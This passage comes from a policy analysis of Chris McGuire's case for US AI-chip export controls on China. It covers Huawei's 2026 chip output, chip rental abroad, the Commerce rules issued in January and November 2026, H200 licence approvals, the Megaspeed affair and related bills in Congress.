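McGuire and Ball both testified at a hearing on chipmaking tools on November 20, 2025. The third witness was Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer at Akin, according to the hearing page, House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Export Control Loopholes* (2025). Witnesses broadly agreed that the existing controls had gaps. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China’s chipmaking* (2025) reports warnings about weak allied controls, poor enforcement and too few staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security.

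Ball chose not to discuss the argument about selling chips, apart from noting the cost to Nvidia and AMD. His view on chipmaking tools was close to McGuire's. He said that Huawei's chips, and all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, depend on ASML's immersion DUV machines. Dutch rules still let some Chinese firms buy one such model to make older kinds of chips, and he said that buyers then stockpile the machines or move them to advanced production lines. Japan's Tokyo Electron can also sell tools much like those that American companies are not allowed to sell. Ball called this "the worst of both worlds," because American firms lose business and China gets the equipment anyway.

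Ball and McGuire differed mostly on how quickly to compel the allies to act. Ball wanted to try diplomacy first and use the foreign direct product rule if talks did not succeed soon. McGuire, who had spent years in such talks, wanted to suspend the allies' exemptions immediately. Ball shared McGuire's concern about China's production of older chips, because a country that dominates ordinary chips could cut off supplies to carmakers and appliance makers. But he left it to Congress to decide whether to restrict that production.

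This agreement is useful to McGuire because Ball worked for the Trump White House and takes the drawbacks of chip controls seriously. But it supports only the half of McGuire's program that covers tools, since someone can accept everything Ball said about them and still want to sell China the H200.

### Rare earths and retaliation

China can also retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths and the magnets made from them, and in 2025 it showed it was willing to withhold them. Doshi said at the briefing that after American tariffs rose to about 140 percent, China restricted rare earths, and the administration backed down because it feared serious disruption to industry. He said China tried again that autumn, before Trump met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea.

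McGuire denies that this gave China "escalation dominance," the ability to keep escalating a dispute beyond what the other side can bear. Big Chinese technology companies still need chips from TSMC, and the United States could cut them off immediately. He gave ChinaTalk the example of the Chinese carmaker BYD, which uses 4-nanometer chips for driver assistance in many of its cars. When American carmakers were about to run out of magnets, Washington could have threatened to cut off BYD's chips until both sides relented, without touching the AI controls. It could also have cut Chinese banks off from the dollar.

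These threats are serious, but they will deter China only if China believes them, as McGuire himself says. He thinks China got the upper hand because Washington was reluctant to use its power. His claim is therefore true of what the United States could do, but doubtful as a forecast. He also says little about how China would respond to losing TSMC's chips. Schneider asked him about one possible danger, based on the theory that China's dependence on Taiwanese factories discourages an invasion. McGuire doubted that this dependence matters much, because he thinks Beijing looks mainly at history and the military balance.

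The timing partly supports McGuire. By his account, China did not retaliate directly against the October 2022 chip rule and only began to respond in 2023 and 2024. The big rare-earth restrictions followed the tariffs. But in the truce that autumn, the United States suspended a control he supported, its new rule on majority-owned subsidiaries, while China paused its rare-earth limits. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) summarizes his objection that China gains more from a freeze because it keeps closing the technology gap.

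### Renting instead of selling

Renting chips to Chinese companies looks like a compromise. The chips stay in someone else's data center, and the customer pays to use them over the internet. Jessica Brandt, another CFR fellow, argued for it at the December 2025 briefing. She said Washington could cut off access at any time, customers would find it harder to secretly pass the computing power to others, and each renewal would be a chance to bargain. Rental would also earn money for American cloud companies, not just Nvidia.

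McGuire had been open to the idea two months earlier. He told ChinaTalk that even if China relied completely on American cloud companies, "in the event of a conflict you could shut that off right away." China could then benefit economically from American AI without owning chips that it could move to military use. He did not quite endorse this, saying that whether it was wise, given the military uses of AI, was "a separate question." He also thought the two countries might end up completely separate anyway.

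In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the rental of computing power to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that data centers anywhere now need a license to provide these companies with large amounts of it. McGuire welcomed the ban on large-scale rental in December, although it also covers American cloud companies and so goes against the arrangement he had been willing to consider.

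The growth of chip rental in between probably explains some of the change. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Chinese customers were reserving capacity there for five to seven years. In December 2025, the month Trump approved the H200, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s. Tencent was legally renting better chips than Nvidia was allowed to sell it. Chinese companies were using foreign data centers to build competing models instead of using American models on American clouds. McGuire had objected to something close to this in his reply to Sacks.

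The new rule also shows that Brandt was right that Washington can restrict rented chips in a way it can't restrict chips already in China. But cutting off access to rented chips works much better against a company that is running a model on them than against one that has finished training it. Once Alibaba has trained a model on rented chips, it can copy the weights to China and run them on whatever chips it has.

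## What the evidence since 2025 shows on the disputed points

McGuire's forecast about Huawei is the easiest to check. He expected the company to make one million AI chips in 2026 in his median case and two million in his high case.

### Huawei's output in 2026

The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese-language report, Eastmoney's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). At that rate Huawei would ship about 1.14 million in the year, slightly above McGuire's median. His estimate for 2025 now looks low, though. IDC counted more than 300,000 in the first half of that year, when his median for the whole year was 400,000. (Shipments aren't quite the same as production, because Huawei could draw on stocks, including the dies TSMC had made for it.)

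In the Chinese market, Huawei has nearly caught up with Nvidia. IDC put Nvidia's share at 34 percent in the first half and Huawei's at 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 percent in a year, to 678,000. By the end of September, Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That wasn't true in the first half by IDC's count, but it may have become true since. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion.

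IDC's shares also imply that companies other than Nvidia and Huawei shipped about 750,000 chips. Some of these may have been AMD's, but most other Chinese chipmakers were growing quickly too. McGuire's main comparison leaves those chipmakers out, so it probably understates what China can make for itself.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia does worldwide in 2026, which is close to McGuire's high case. This agreement is useful because Epoch AI, unlike McGuire, has no policy of its own to defend. Its estimate allows for stockpiled and smuggled HBM, and for slower memory that Huawei can use instead. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

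Memory supply is therefore the constraint to watch. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, but Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Huawei's output could grow faster than Epoch AI expects if it has found a Chinese supplier that can expand. If it is using up a stockpile, the shortage will get worse.

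McGuire's forecast that Huawei's share would fall to 2 percent in 2027 looks more doubtful, because it assumed that Huawei's chips would hardly improve. According to TrendForce's summary of his report, Huawei would have nothing better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, and the 960 would probably not be widely available until 2028. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters, which means early 2027 if counted from McGuire's date. Huawei also admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so an earlier launch may not add many good chips. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

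### How far behind Chinese models are

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, one of the military uses McGuire worries about most, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts open-weight models six to seven months behind. Both figures cover only released models and exclude Chinese models that aren't open-weight.

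In April, Mallaby had put the overall gap at three to six months, so there is no sign yet that it is widening. McGuire expects it to widen as models need more chips, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some reason to doubt this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

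A Chinese company could manage a training run of that size. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and training might achieve 40 percent of that. At that speed, 30,000 H200s would take a little over three months. The 15,000 Blackwell chips that Tencent arranged to rent from a Japanese company would take about as long, since each is more than twice as fast.

Kaplan also says that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude, Anthropic's model, have typically been too high. McGuire's figure of 4.2-fold annual growth in the largest training runs probably depends on such estimates. If the estimates for other companies' recent models are also too high, the growth he expects to leave China behind is slower than he thinks.

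Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and companies need them to serve users. A shortage could therefore hurt a Chinese lab even if it had enough chips for one big training run.

The small gap alone doesn't show that the controls have failed. Chinese labs have trained models on Nvidia chips that they bought while it was legal, rented abroad or got through smugglers, and they have used distillation to learn from American models. If they had depended on Huawei alone, they might be much further behind. But McGuire can't count the present gap as a success either, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. China might have drawn level, or the gap might be three months anyway. A better test will come if Chinese labs lose access to rented and smuggled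 chips.

### The January 2026 rule

The Commerce Department put Trump's H200 decision into a formal rule on January 13, 2026. Officials had previously refused nearly all applications to sell such chips to China, and the rule told them to consider each one separately. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) describe the main conditions:

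- The rule sets ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. McGuire says this allows chips 13 times as powerful as before.
- For each product, a company may ship China no more than half as many chips as it ships to customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order or take manufacturing capacity from American customers.
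- The exporter must also certify that nobody will use the chips for military or intelligence purposes, and that the buyer screens its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the product.

The rule kept a presumption against exports to Chinese-owned data centers outside China. McGuire thought this had a drawback, because it would send all the American chips to China itself, where companies could use them for training and other sensitive work.

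His main objection was that the rule would either stop nearly all sales or fail to protect anything. High-bandwidth memory was so scarce that he doubted any exporter could honestly certify that selling chips to China would not reduce the supply for American customers. The likely buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which had ties to the Chinese military and security services, so he didn't see how anyone could credibly promise to keep the chips from the military. Officials would have to refuse the sales if they took the certifications seriously, and would have almost no way to prove one false if they accepted them at face value.

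McGuire estimated that the volume cap would allow about one million H200s, and perhaps another million H100s because the cap applies to each product separately. He said that one million H200s would increase the compute China installed in 2026 by 250 percent, compared with using only its own chips and none that were rented or smuggled. The 250 percent figure implies that Chinese chipmakers would supply the equivalent of 400,000 H200s, or 500,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

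That baseline is hard to reconcile with his forecast a month earlier. His median case had Huawei alone making a million chips in 2026, some of them new chips weaker than the 910C. On that forecast, a million H200s would add between 125 and 160 percent to China's domestic supply, depending on how weak the new chips were. That would still more than double the supply, but 250 percent looks too high, especially now that Huawei is on course to exceed his median forecast.

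McGuire calculated that if Washington applied the rule's 50 percent formula to Blackwell chips in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million of them and increase its new compute more than tenfold.

### Approvals and deliveries

From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million AMD and Nvidia chips that American companies asked to sell to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000, half from AMD and half from Nvidia, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

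These numbers partly support McGuire's warning. The Pentagon lists both Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, and the certifications didn't stop officials from approving sales to them. The committee also says Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts as go-betweens for some sales.

But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the tables, dated May 11, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped." In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). So nearly all of the 678,000 Nvidia chips IDC counted in the first half must have been other models, or H200s that arrived without a license.

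Licensed deliveries picked up that summer and then stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of what McGuire thought the cap allowed. On November 17 Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

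Beijing probably did more than Washington to keep the number down. It restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies wanted more compute. Several big internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong until Beijing approved their import. The Hong Kong figure comes from unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion in sales unless Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of those chips as sold. If the figure is right, Beijing could add the equivalent of 750,000 910Cs to China's supply at any time by letting the chips in.

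McGuire expected China to welcome Nvidia's chips alongside Huawei's because it needed both. Beijing was instead willing to give up a lot of compute to protect its own chip industry, perhaps partly because Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. This also weakens Huang's argument, since American chips can't keep Chinese developers loyal to Nvidia if Beijing won't let them in.

### Megaspeed

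By late 2026 the bigger problem was chips that needed no license because the buyer didn't appear to be a Chinese company. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips this way. McGuire described the company's history on December 5, relying largely on New York Times reporting.

In October 2023, the United States banned AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, transferred Megaspeed to a new Singapore firm. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then signed up as its main customer, and lenders and investors put in billions.

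None of this proves a crime. Before November 2026, a truly Singaporean company could buy Nvidia chips without a license and rent them to Alibaba. The sales to Megaspeed would have been illegal without a license if its real headquarters were in China, which is what McGuire means when he calls it a Chinese shell company. Sending the chips to China would have been a separate violation. Nvidia's liability depends largely on what it knew. It reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. One of those customers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

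US agencies say they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the administration blacklisted it in November 2026, according to headlines collected by the Council on Foreign Relations. Jensen Huang resigned that month over allegations that included an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, but he was back as chief executive when he testified to Congress in December.

In a statement to a House hearing on December 1, Jensen Huang said he didn't believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information, and he denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). He also said it was his "firm belief" that Nvidia had not broken American law (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*).

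Two days later Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where leaders of both parties were hostile. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). By McGuire's account, Huang said he probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking Nvidia chips into China. He also said he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he couldn't answer for who bought from his customers. This defense is weaker than his House statement that Megaspeed diverted nothing, though McGuire's paraphrase may exaggerate the change.

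McGuire complained that Huang wouldn't say how many chips Megaspeed had received. Without that number, nobody outside the investigation can tell how much the affair added to China's compute.

The affair also casts doubt on McGuire's written claim in December 2025 that there was no known large Chinese-owned AI data center outside China. The claim may have been formally correct, since Megaspeed was Singaporean, but it was wrong in substance if Megaspeed was really a Chinese company. The investigation had begun while McGuire was still in government, but he may not have known about it or been free to mention it.

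Megaspeed makes McGuire's overall case harder to judge. If many chips reached China despite the controls, that would help explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones. It would also make it harder to believe that the United States can enforce the strict limits he wants.

### The November rule and the bills in Congress

The Commerce Department responded on November 16 with the rule that restricted large-scale chip rental to Chinese companies. The rule also requires a license to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. This license requirement fits McGuire's preference for controls on whole countries, because an exporter now needs permission to ship to Singapore even if the buyer's papers look genuine. The rule also restored Biden-era restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

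McGuire called the rule a positive step but said more work was needed. The controls he described still allowed the sale of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, which is how Aivres could buy them legally. Enforcement also depends on an administration that has often avoided confronting Beijing. At a July hearing, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that Commerce had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest such gap in over a decade. A Republican attacked guidance that he said let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a license should report themselves.

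Congress was trying to limit the administration's discretion. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition. McGuire says the bill would prohibit Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. The committee says it has also advanced the Chip Security Act, which would strengthen safeguards against diversion of exported chips.

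McGuire expected Congress to pass three export control measures by the end of the year, including the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. He would deny China all AI chips, but the AI Overwatch Act would not rule out H200 sales. It writes some of the January rule's security conditions into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026).
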